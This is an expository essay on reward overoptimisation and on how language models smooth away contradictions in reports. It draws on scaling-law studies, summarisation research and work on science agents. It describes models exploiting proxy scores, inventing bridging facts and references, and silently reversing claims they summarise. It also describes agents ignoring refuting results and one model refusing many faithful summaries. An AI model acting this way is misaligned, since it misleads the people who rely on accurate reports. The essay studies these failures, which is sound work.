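Suppose an incident report has a limit of 300 words and the grader scores only clarity and the flow of the story. A sentence about the temperature log uses words that could improve either, so some report without that sentence would score higher. This argument depends on the competition for space. It would fail if there were no word limit and mentioning the log didn't weaken the story, and the log might well stay in the report.

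Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that reaching the minimum isn't necessarily bad. The loss can grow without limit only if the missing attribute can fall far enough and nothing can keep the overall value above a fixed level while any attribute is pushed to extremes. In their worked example, a content feed has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being), and its designers optimise the two that are easiest to measure. Total value rises briefly, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

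A single report can lose only so much value, because at worst it omits the log. But that omission may be enough to make the clinic repair the wrong part. The two researchers suggest revising the proxy during optimisation so that whatever has been falling counts again.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Testing any of this with people is expensive, since each point on a curve needs thousands of new judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its score as the truth and called it the gold score. This model chose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. They could then optimise a language model against a proxy and check the gold score at every stage at little expense.

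To measure how much optimisation had taken place, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models write any given output equally often, and large if the new model often writes things the old one hardly ever did. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, which changes only the mix of outputs that are selected, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for sixteen samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

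In both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept going up. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the curves that fitted the gold score were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the method and on the proxy (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the training strength above). Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and all the gain is gone at twice that distance. For RL the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance.

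Best-of-n moves away from the original model slowly as the number of samples grows. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the peak would come at about 150 samples, and it would take about 24 million to lose the whole gain. RL isn't slowed in this way, because every step starts from the model that the previous step produced. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they checked it with up to 60,000.

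With larger proxies and more comparisons, the gold score fell less steeply. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Making the optimised language model larger changed surprisingly little. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, though the study compared only these two sizes.

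Gao and colleagues also tried to match their curves to the forms of Goodhart's law. Independent, normally distributed noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, as in the first row of the best-of-sixteen table. The gold score did fall, so there must have been another cause, which they expected to be mostly extremal Goodhart.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the RL curve to methods that train a model directly on preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The RL formula fit the results with about half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for length, a suspected cause of overoptimisation, did not stop it and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a score can leave the underlying problem intact.

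The "true" score in all these curves comes from a model. Gao and colleagues' gold score predicts which outputs human graders would prefer in general instruction-following, so it measures neither accuracy nor narrative quality. They say their setup can't capture a gap between what graders prefer and what people really want, including cases where graders pick an output that only appears to do the job. A persuasive but wrong incident report is such a case, and its gold score could keep rising throughout while its accuracy fell.

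### How far a given amount of data allows

The 2022 curves left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in the true score grows roughly as

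$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

This formula rests on two upper bounds. The derivation assumes that the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A model that stays within divergence $K$ can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the proxy is. The second bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. This bound therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

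The practical advice is to let the divergence $K$ grow in step with $\log M$. A smaller divergence misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. The formula gives only an upper limit, which flattens out. Whether the true score then stays level or falls depends on the proxy.

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. With clean labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. When they added noise so that about a third of the labels disagreed with the gold score, it explained around 95% to 96% for the two smaller proxies. Plain $\log M$ explained almost as much as the formula with the smallest proxy, 99.0% against 99.2%, so the results support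 steeply diminishing returns more strongly than they support this exact curve.

This experiment has the same main limitation as the earlier one. Another model's judgments stand in for the truth, no human labeled the responses, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing responses without training a new model. More comparisons make the proxy match the preferences of whoever supplies them more closely, so if those graders prefer the tidy report, the proxy will learn that preference more exactly.

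### Rare and very large errors

So far the error in the score has been moderate, but some graders occasionally make an enormous mistake, and choosing the highest-scoring report favors those mistakes. Suppose a judge's grades follow accuracy closely, except that one report in a thousand contains a phrase that adds a huge bonus, which varies in size. Among sixteen reports, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one has the bonus. Among 10,000, several almost certainly will, and the one with the biggest bonus will win, so the winner will be about as accurate as a report picked at random.

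Whether selecting for a higher score lowers accuracy depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as its size grows. An error has light tails if this probability falls at least exponentially, as in a normal distribution, and heavy tails if it falls more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* reports only a very weak effect for normal errors. But when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The very highest scores then indicate errors, although moderately high scores still indicate good outputs.

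When the error has heavy tails, the usual safeguard can also fail. This safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, often proportional to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that, with heavy-tailed error, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

A hypothetical example shows how little the model has to change for this to happen. Suppose the chance of a style bonus larger than $s$ is $1/s^2$, so that a bonus above one million occurs once in a trillion outputs. Suppose the model is then changed to write such an output once in a thousand tries and otherwise behave as before. The average reward rises by at least 1,000, while the divergence is only about 0.02 nats, a small fraction of the divergence from best-of-16. Average accuracy hardly changes, because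 the model generates 999 outputs in a thousand as it did before. If the bonus followed a bell curve instead, a one-in-a-trillion value would be only seven standard deviations above the mean, and the same change would raise the average by 0.007 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found tails that looked light, though they caution that future sources of reward may differ. An LLM judge that grades from 0 to 3 can't give an enormous score, so this danger is small for rubric scores. But light tails aren't enough to make a score safe. Bell curves have light tails, and accuracy still fell in the last row of the best-of-sixteen table.

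### What a penalty on distance can prevent

With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the developer maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the divergence. The best possible model for this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This is the same reweighting as in the example with three kinds of report, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 give the rows where accuracy is 1.13, 0.92 and 0.53, respectively. In that example, a fairly strong penalty would have stopped training close to the best point. When accuracy and style are jointly normal, the change in accuracy is $\mathrm{Cov}(V,U)/\lambda$, so doubling the penalty halves the change but doesn't alter its direction. If accuracy falls from the first step, the penalty can only make it fall less.

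*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a reward that is a weighted mix of true quality and a spurious feature. The spurious part can dominate what the model learns to write more when the penalty is weaker. Gans also constructs a case where the reward appears to predict quality well in the training data, but training on it still lowers quality.

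The penalty works best against outputs that the starting model would almost never write. If training makes a one-in-a-billion string of gibberish the model's only answer, the divergence is about 21 nats, and few rewards would be large enough to offset the penalty. The starting model in the example already writes the tidy report one time in ten, so training it to write nothing else produces a divergence of only 2.3 nats. Smoothing is already present in ordinary prose, so the penalty gives little protection against it.

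In Gao and colleagues' RL runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was much the same as that of stopping training early, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

So the developer still has to decide where to stop. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which studies systems far more capable than today's report-writing models, proves that under its conditions the right limit on capability both averts disaster and yields valuable results. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), a position paper, argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Both claims can be true, because a good stopping point can exist without anyone knowing where it is. The successful prediction by Gao and colleagues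 doesn't refute the second claim, because they had the gold score to fit their curve to, and a developer training on a coherence score has no equivalent measure of accuracy.

Optimisation of this kind does not lower accuracy as long as accuracy and score have a non-negative covariance among the model's current outputs to the same prompt. A developer can estimate that covariance during training by having someone compare a sample of outputs with the evidence. The sample can't be tiny, because the correlation may be weak even when accuracy is falling. In the −0.6 row, where accuracy falls, its correlation with the total score is only about −0.12, and detecting that with 80% probability takes roughly 500 checked outputs.

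## How contradictions disappear from an output

A model writing the clinic's report on the spoiled refrigerator can obscure the conflicting temperature log in several ways. The table shows five such edits, with the scores a strict grader might give on the four-level story scale.

| Edit | Wording in the report | Score | Claims true? | Evidence reported? | Confidence justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
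| None (the full report) | "The inside warmed two hours before the compressor stopped. The cause is unclear." | 2/3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omit the conflicting item | "The compressor failed overnight, and the vaccine spoiled." | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Merge two claims into a vaguer one | "The inside warmed around the time the compressor failed." | 1 | Roughly | Partly | No |
| Delete a qualifier | "The compressor may already have been failing" becomes "was already failing" | 1 | Unknown | Yes | No |
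| Present a disputed claim as settled | "The cause was compressor failure," with the log in an appendix | 1 | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Invent a fact that bridges the gap | "The log's clock was two hours slow." | 1 | No | Yes | No |

Every edit leaves the reader too sure of the cause, but only the last adds a claim the model made up. The invented clock error also lets the report include all six findings and still read as one neat story, so a grader who only checked that each finding was included would give it full marks.

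### When leaving something out misleads

A summary has to omit things. If the clinic's file included the refrigerator's serial number and the price of the vaccine, a report could skip them without being dishonest. The first edit misleads if restoring the omitted item would noticeably change what a reader should conclude, how sure they should be, or what they should do.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the test more exact:

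$$\text{odds with the log} = \text{odds without it} \times \frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{compressor at fault})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{something else at fault})}$$

Suppose the other five findings put the odds that the compressor was at fault at 9 to 1, or 90%, and a log like this one is four times as likely if the trouble started elsewhere. The log then lowers the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. At 90% the clinic might reasonably order a new compressor, but at 69% it should probably check the door seal and the refrigerant first. The serial number is equally likely either way, so omitting it doesn't change the odds.

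Small omissions can add up. If a report dropped ten independent findings, each only 1.2 times as likely under another cause as under the reported one, their combined effect would be a factor of about 6.2, which is larger than the log's.

Some conflicts between sources don't need reporting. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), a paper on models that answer from search results, distinguishes real disagreements of opinion or research from conflicts caused by outdated sources. A summary can usually drop the outdated figure. For news, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses a prompt with a threshold similar to the test above. When articles disagree on "a materially significant fact", such as the number of casualties, the model should give both versions and attribute them, even if one is more widely repeated.

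### Lost qualifiers

The best measurements of deleted qualifiers come from summaries of science. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. It counted three ways of broadening a conclusion: applying a finding about a specific group to a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation.

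For example, one trial found that dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already drew a broad conclusion by this standard. Many more of the summaries did, and for three of the four models below, an explicit instruction not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse:

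| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*. Those experts write for other doctors, so the gap might be smaller if the models' summaries were compared with ones written by university press offices.

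The measure is strict enough to count a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as broadening, though many readers would barely notice the difference. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether other research justified the broader conclusions. But a reader who asks for a summary of one paper wants that paper's conclusion, and the dulaglutide example shows that the lost details can matter to a doctor. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may have different rates.

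### Reports from sources that disagree

A single abstract seldom contradicts itself, but in *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do when their sources contradict each other. They took 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and web pages on both sides of each. They asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to use those pages to write a three-paragraph report on each subject. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, another asked for caution and hedging, and a third gave detailed rules on attributing claims and noting conflicts.

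The researchers used a language model to split each report into single claims and compare every claim with every page. The score was the share of claims that at least one page supported and at least one page contradicted. With the plain prompt, the score was between 51% and 54%. The detailed rules lowered it by only about one percentage point for the two GPT models and raised it by two for Qwen.

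The score can't show that the models hid half of the disputes, because a balanced report can score as badly as a one-sided one. Suppose a report states that the log points to the door and the burnt-out winding points to the compressor. The scorer may split this into two claims, each of which some evidence contradicts. Liu and colleagues raise this problem and call the results suggestive.

Pointing out the specific conflicts worked somewhat better than asking for balance. In a second experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions using search results, then received a list of the conflicts between their answer and those results, and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% with the list, compared with 86.8% with a prompt that only encouraged it to pay attention to the evidence. Three other models scored about a point higher with the list than with that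 prompt.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that summaries are more stable and faithful when a separate step merges the conflicting views before writing starts. When a model reconciles the views as it writes, the result depends heavily on the prompt and on how capable the model is. You would expect this if models sometimes resolve a disagreement in whichever way makes the next sentence easiest to write, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation directly.

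### Invented content in long research reports

Deep-research agents search the web over many steps and then write a long report. They often find too little on a topic they have to cover, which is when inventing a fact to bridge the gap would help most.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) sorts the failures in about 1,000 such reports into 14 types. The most common, at 19% of all failures, was content that looked professional but had no support, such as invented methods or references. One report can have several failures or none, so the share of reports with such content may not be 19%. The team calls this type "strategic content fabrication", which implies an intention that nobody can establish by reading reports. The team found that fabrication tended to occur alongside a failure to gather enough information.

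The team also scored the reports for comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they followed instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research came first and Kimi K2 second. The team's formula implies that, over 100 tasks, Gemini had 29 failures at the writing stage and Kimi K2 had 87. Those failures include padding and poor formatting as well as fabrication, and the scoring compared every report with a reference written by Gemini. Still, a system can evidently score well on quality and fail often at the writing stage.

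*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted overlooked contradictions and unsupported claims in 100 reports from each of two systems. Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, overlooked conflicting sources or relied too heavily on one source in 10 reports, and made unsupported claims in 25. For Step Deep Research, running on Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 23 and 80. GPT-5 also judged the reports, which may have favoured Open Deep Research.

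Of the 23 Step reports that neglected contradictions, 18 (78%) also made unsupported claims, which is about the rate among all Step reports. Yu and colleagues see a dangerous combination in the reports with both problems, but these figures don't show that the two tend to occur together. In Open Deep Research they did, with unsupported claims in 9 of the 10 reports that neglected contradictions, compared with 25% of all its reports. Ten reports are too few to support much of a conclusion, especially as all nine had also drifted from the task.

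Invented references are easier to count, because a web address either exists or doesn't. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that two deep-research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, while eight ordinary models with search invented 4.8%. The agents' figure combines 13.3% for Gemini's agent with 3.5% for OpenAI's, so writing long reports doesn't by itself make a model invent more addresses than ordinary search models do. A citation with a real address can still be inaccurate. *ReportBench* (2025) gives examples of claims that depart from the source they cite, as well as links to pages that don't exist.

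### Defending an early mistake

A model can also invent a claim to fit its own earlier answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often got wrong (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). The models gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one more false claim. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. So the models often had the knowledge to avoid the second error but made it because it fitted the first.

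A model's own earlier words also shape what it predicts next. According to *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a false statement in the text strengthens the association with further false ones. If the clinic's report opens with "Compressor failure spoiled the vaccine," the model is more likely to mention a slow clock when it discusses the log.

The 2023 rates describe models that developers have since replaced. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they no longer commit to an answer first, although a wrong step early in the reasoning could have the same effect. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how newer models respond to a challenge. Given the list of conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 74% of the wrong answers that conflicted with the search results, and GPT-4.1 Mini corrected 37%. Neither figure measures how often the models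 would have defended a mistake without that list.

### Silent departures from the source

Models can also remove a conflict between a document and what they learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of invented announcements, each describing the result of a large study. The two announcements in a pair differed only in the central claim. In one pair, the first recommended that infants sleep on their backs, which is the standard medical advice, and the second recommended that they sleep on their stomachs. A model's summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if it added a separate note that the claim might be wrong.

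All 22 models and training checkpoints summarised claims less faithfully when the claims conflicted with their training. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which faithfully summarised 99% of the documents that did not conflict with its training and 67% of those that did.

Claude refused to summarise 47% of the safety-related documents that conflicted with its training, which the user can at least see. Other models reversed the claim without telling the user, so a reader would believe the study had recommended that infants sleep on their backs. That advice is correct, but the summary misreports the study the user asked about.

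In Tulu 3, a family of open models with published intermediate versions, the reversals became much more common after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The 70-billion-parameter version's gap was 4.2 points after the previous stage, in which it learned from example answers, and 31.2 points after preference optimisation. On safety-related documents, silent reversals rose from 6% of summaries to 47%, while summaries that only weakened the claim rose from 2% to 5%.

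To find the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without safety data. After preference training, the model without safety data was 7.5 points more faithful on safety-related documents but slightly less faithful on facts and mathematics, so the overall gap barely changed. But when the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was always preferred, and repeated only the preference training, the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7.

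Many departures from the source made the text less smooth. Some models changed "confirmed" to "claims", inserted words such as "debunked", or added a correction after the claim. When asked directly to summarise 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time. In these summaries they almost never reversed the claim silently, and usually added doubt instead. A grader who wanted one consistent story would probably mark such summaries down, so a general push towards neat accounts can't explain them.

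The study examines safety and preference training rather than training on a coherence score. It also tracks one central claim per document and allows a summary to omit minor details, so it provides little evidence about omissions like the missing log.

Asking models to be faithful was an unreliable fix, as in the work on scientific summaries. It helped most models but made 5 of 15 worse. The instruction barred models from adding their own judgement, and Gemma 3 12B then stopped adding the separate notes that had let it report a claim faithfully while disagreeing with it.

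### Telling the causes apart

Next-word prediction could smooth over contradictions even without a grader. In most incident reports, the evidence probably agrees with the diagnosis, so a model trained on them will assign a higher probability to text in which the two agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more generally that training objectives would produce errors even if every training text were true.

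Comparing a model before and after post-training can separate this cause from later ones. Zahraei and colleagues did this with OLMo 3, another open model, checking how often each version preferred a faithful summary to an unfaithful one. After post-training, the model preferred the faithful summary less often on safety-related documents but more often on factual and contested subjects.

Randomness in word choice also affects how broad a model's conclusions are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they set this randomness to zero than when they used a common higher setting. Training can't explain the difference, because the setting changes only how a model picks its words.

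The effects of length limits and instructions to be concise are harder to assess, because none of these researchers compared the same summary at several lengths. A simple test would be to request the refrigerator report in 50, 150 and 500 words, with and without an instruction to be concise, and check which versions mention the log. If it is still missing at 500 words, lack of space isn't the reason. Even at 50 words, the limit doesn't explain why the model dropped the log and kept the rattling noise.

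To isolate the effect of rewarding readability, researchers would need to train two copies of the same model, reward only one for readability, and give both the same conflicting files. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* comes closest to this design. It kept the earlier training stage fixed and rebuilt the preference pairs, but this changed the preference for faithfulness, not for readability.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models overgeneralise because human raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, but they didn't test this. The Claude models also went through preference training but stayed much closer to the original abstracts than most other models did. If raters are the cause, the effect must depend on which answers they preferred and how the developers used those preferences.

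## How evidence against the main account loses its weight

Discounting means giving evidence less weight than it deserves. A model's report on the spoiled refrigerator can include all six findings, quote the temperature log in full, and make none of the smoothing edits, but still reach the wrong conclusion because it discounts the log.

### How far the log should move the conclusion

Suppose the other five findings give 4 to 1 odds, or 80%, that the compressor was at fault, and that a log like this one is 10 times as likely if something else was. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1/10, which gives 4 to 10, or 29%. A model that treats the log as only twice as likely if something else was at fault multiplies by 1/2 instead and gets 2 to 1, or 67%.

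One way to measure the error is to put an exponent $w$ on the evidence:

$$\text{stated odds} = \text{odds without the log} \times \left(\frac{P(\text{log} \mid \text{compressor at fault})}{P(\text{log} \mid \text{something else at fault})}\right)^{w}$$

| Treatment of the log | $w$ | Odds for the compressor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| Discounted | 0.30 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
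| Ignored | 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A value above 1 would mean that the model overreacted to the log.

Temperature loggers do fail, so doubting the log can be reasonable, but the factor of 10 already includes that doubt. Suppose the log would look like this 5% of the time if the compressor was at fault, mostly because of faulty loggers, and 50% of the time if it wasn't. Anyone who starts from that ratio and then discounts the log again because "it's probably a bad sensor" counts the same doubt twice.

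The conclusion can also be too strong even when the log keeps its full weight. If the clinic started at even odds and the five findings were independent and equally strong, each would be about 1.32 times as likely with a faulty compressor as without one, since 1.32 to the fifth power is about 4. If each finding looks slightly stronger because it fits the diagnosis, and its factor becomes 1.5, the odds before the log rise from about 4 to 1 to 7.6 to 1. The final probability is then 43% instead of 29%.

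### Re-rating the evidence to fit a verdict

People do something like this when they judge a difficult case. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to act as judges in an invented lawsuit. Quest, a software company, was suing Smith, an investor. Smith had posted a negative message online about Quest's prospects shortly before its share price collapsed and it went bankrupt. Each side made six arguments. The two sides disagreed, for example, about whether the message was well founded, whether Smith was vindictive, and whether the internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

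Before the students heard of the case, they rated the same arguments in short, unrelated scenarios, on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The researchers excluded six students who changed sides. The other 48 split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, but 75% of them chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. Their ratings of the arguments had shifted to fit their verdicts.

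The lawsuit had no correct verdict, so nobody could say which students had weighed the arguments properly. The shift is still suspicious, because the arguments have little to do with one another. For example, whether the internet resembles a newspaper doesn't bear on Smith's motives. *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001) also reports that changing one of the twelve arguments to favour one side more produced more verdicts for that side and changed the ratings of all the other arguments, including unrelated ones.

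Most of the shift in the students' ratings came before they gave a verdict, so they weren't simply justifying one. Simon and colleagues had told half of the 48 students to wait for another judge's ruling, and these students rated the arguments while they waited. They had already stated a preliminary leaning, which might have committed them to it, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 50 students and asked half of them for a leaning only after the ratings. Those students' ratings also shifted before they decided. In further experiments, ratings shifted when students were asked only to memorise or understand the case.

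Holyoak and Simon explain these results with a network in which each argument and each verdict is a unit. Units that support each other have a positive link, and units that conflict have a negative one. The links work in both directions, so an argument strengthens a verdict and the verdict then strengthens the argument. The network keeps adjusting until it settles, usually with one set of mutually supporting units active and the rival set suppressed. It maximises a coherence score, and it can raise that score by changing the strength of each piece of evidence. Bayes' rule doesn't allow this, because how likely the log is under each cause can't depend on which cause the investigator has come to favour.

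The network is a theory of human judgement, not of how language models work. But it shows how a coherence score could lead to discounting contrary evidence if nothing held the weight of the evidence fixed. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read describe this discounting as a useful way to turn ambiguous, conflicting cues into conclusions people can act on.

People also find it hard to notice when they are distorting evidence to fit a conclusion. Holyoak and Simon's students misremembered their first ratings as closer to their final ones. Warnings may not help much. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of ways for juries to reach verdicts, describes research in which mock jurors distorted new evidence to favour their existing beliefs even after being told not to.

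### Agents that pass over their own results

An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code or calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Developers now use agents for scientific analysis, where the evidence arrives one result at a time and a log of each run records what the agent did with it.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, including molecular simulation and identifying the metal ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as, for instance, a hypothesis, a test or a change of belief, and the researchers searched the labelled runs for patterns. In 68% of these runs, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 26%,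 it revised a belief after a result refuted it.

One of the tested models therefore labelled the runs, including its own. On 25 runs that people also labelled, it agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so careless labelling probably isn't the explanation.

The two percentages are harder to interpret. A run counts towards the 68% if the pattern occurs in it at all, regardless of what the agent did with its other results and whether the unused result supported or contradicted its hypothesis. The rate was highest (82%) in domains where the agent mainly followed a known procedure, and lowest (60%) where it had to test hypotheses. Many results in a known procedure only confirm that a step worked, and ignoring those may be harmless. The 26% is a share of all sampled runs, including any without a refuting result, so it isn't the rate at which agents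 respond to refutation.

To tell harmless neglect from discounting, researchers need to know the right conclusion and which results point to it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) simulated organisms, each a network of 20 genes with one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and watch what happened to three traits. It had to name the fault before it could attempt a repair. Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate what every experiment would show under every possible fault.

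In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one other fault fitted the initial symptoms but an available experiment could rule it out. Agents ran at least one such experiment before their diagnosis in 91% of sessions on these organisms, but they were right in only 30% of those sessions. They typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing the evidence, so they had time to use it. In one session, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008, but the agent still named G008 fourteen experiments later.

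That agent's repair worked. All seven models repaired faults more often than they diagnosed them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. A change elsewhere in the network can make up for a fault without removing it, much as a more powerful compressor might keep the vaccine cold in a refrigerator with a leaking door, so someone who checked only whether the repair worked would have found nothing wrong.

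### Reversing the data

Nobody can tell from a single run whether evidence determined the answer. An agent that analyses a data file correctly and gives the right answer may have got it from the analysis, or may have known it all along. The only way to distinguish the two cases is to change the file and run the agent again.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. One question asks which of four genes identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in samples of human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. In the original file, PECAM1 is far more active in those cells than in others. Zhang and Li made three further versions:

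- In the unchanged-evidence version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which shouldn't affect the answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1 from the file.
- In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data now favour PAX7.

An agent earns credit for what they call evidence-grounded accuracy only if it passes three tests on the same question:

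$$P(\text{right on the original} \;\text{and}\; \text{reacts to withdrawal} \;\text{and}\; \text{follows the reversal})$$

Reacting means giving a different answer or stating that the data don't support one.

| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Follows reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
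| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Averaged over the three Claude models, accuracy was 95% with the data and 83% without any, while evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than running an agent twice, so the drop isn't due to chance variation. Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, though part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying anything was missing.

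The 41% figure overstates how often agents discount evidence, because withdrawing data leaves nothing to discount. With PECAM1 removed from the data, an agent that knows the other three genes mark other kinds of cell can reasonably choose PECAM1 by elimination, and the question had no option to decline. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data and never on the original data. So agents could often tell that the evidence was missing, but without that option they had to pick an answer.

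Reversed data are the better test. The Claude agents followed the reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. In one question, the researchers moved the activity of RHO, a gene typical of the eye's rod cells, to the cone cells. Sonnet found the high values in the cones but wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods" from general knowledge. The sensor-fault explanation for the refrigerator's log also treats conflicting data as an error.

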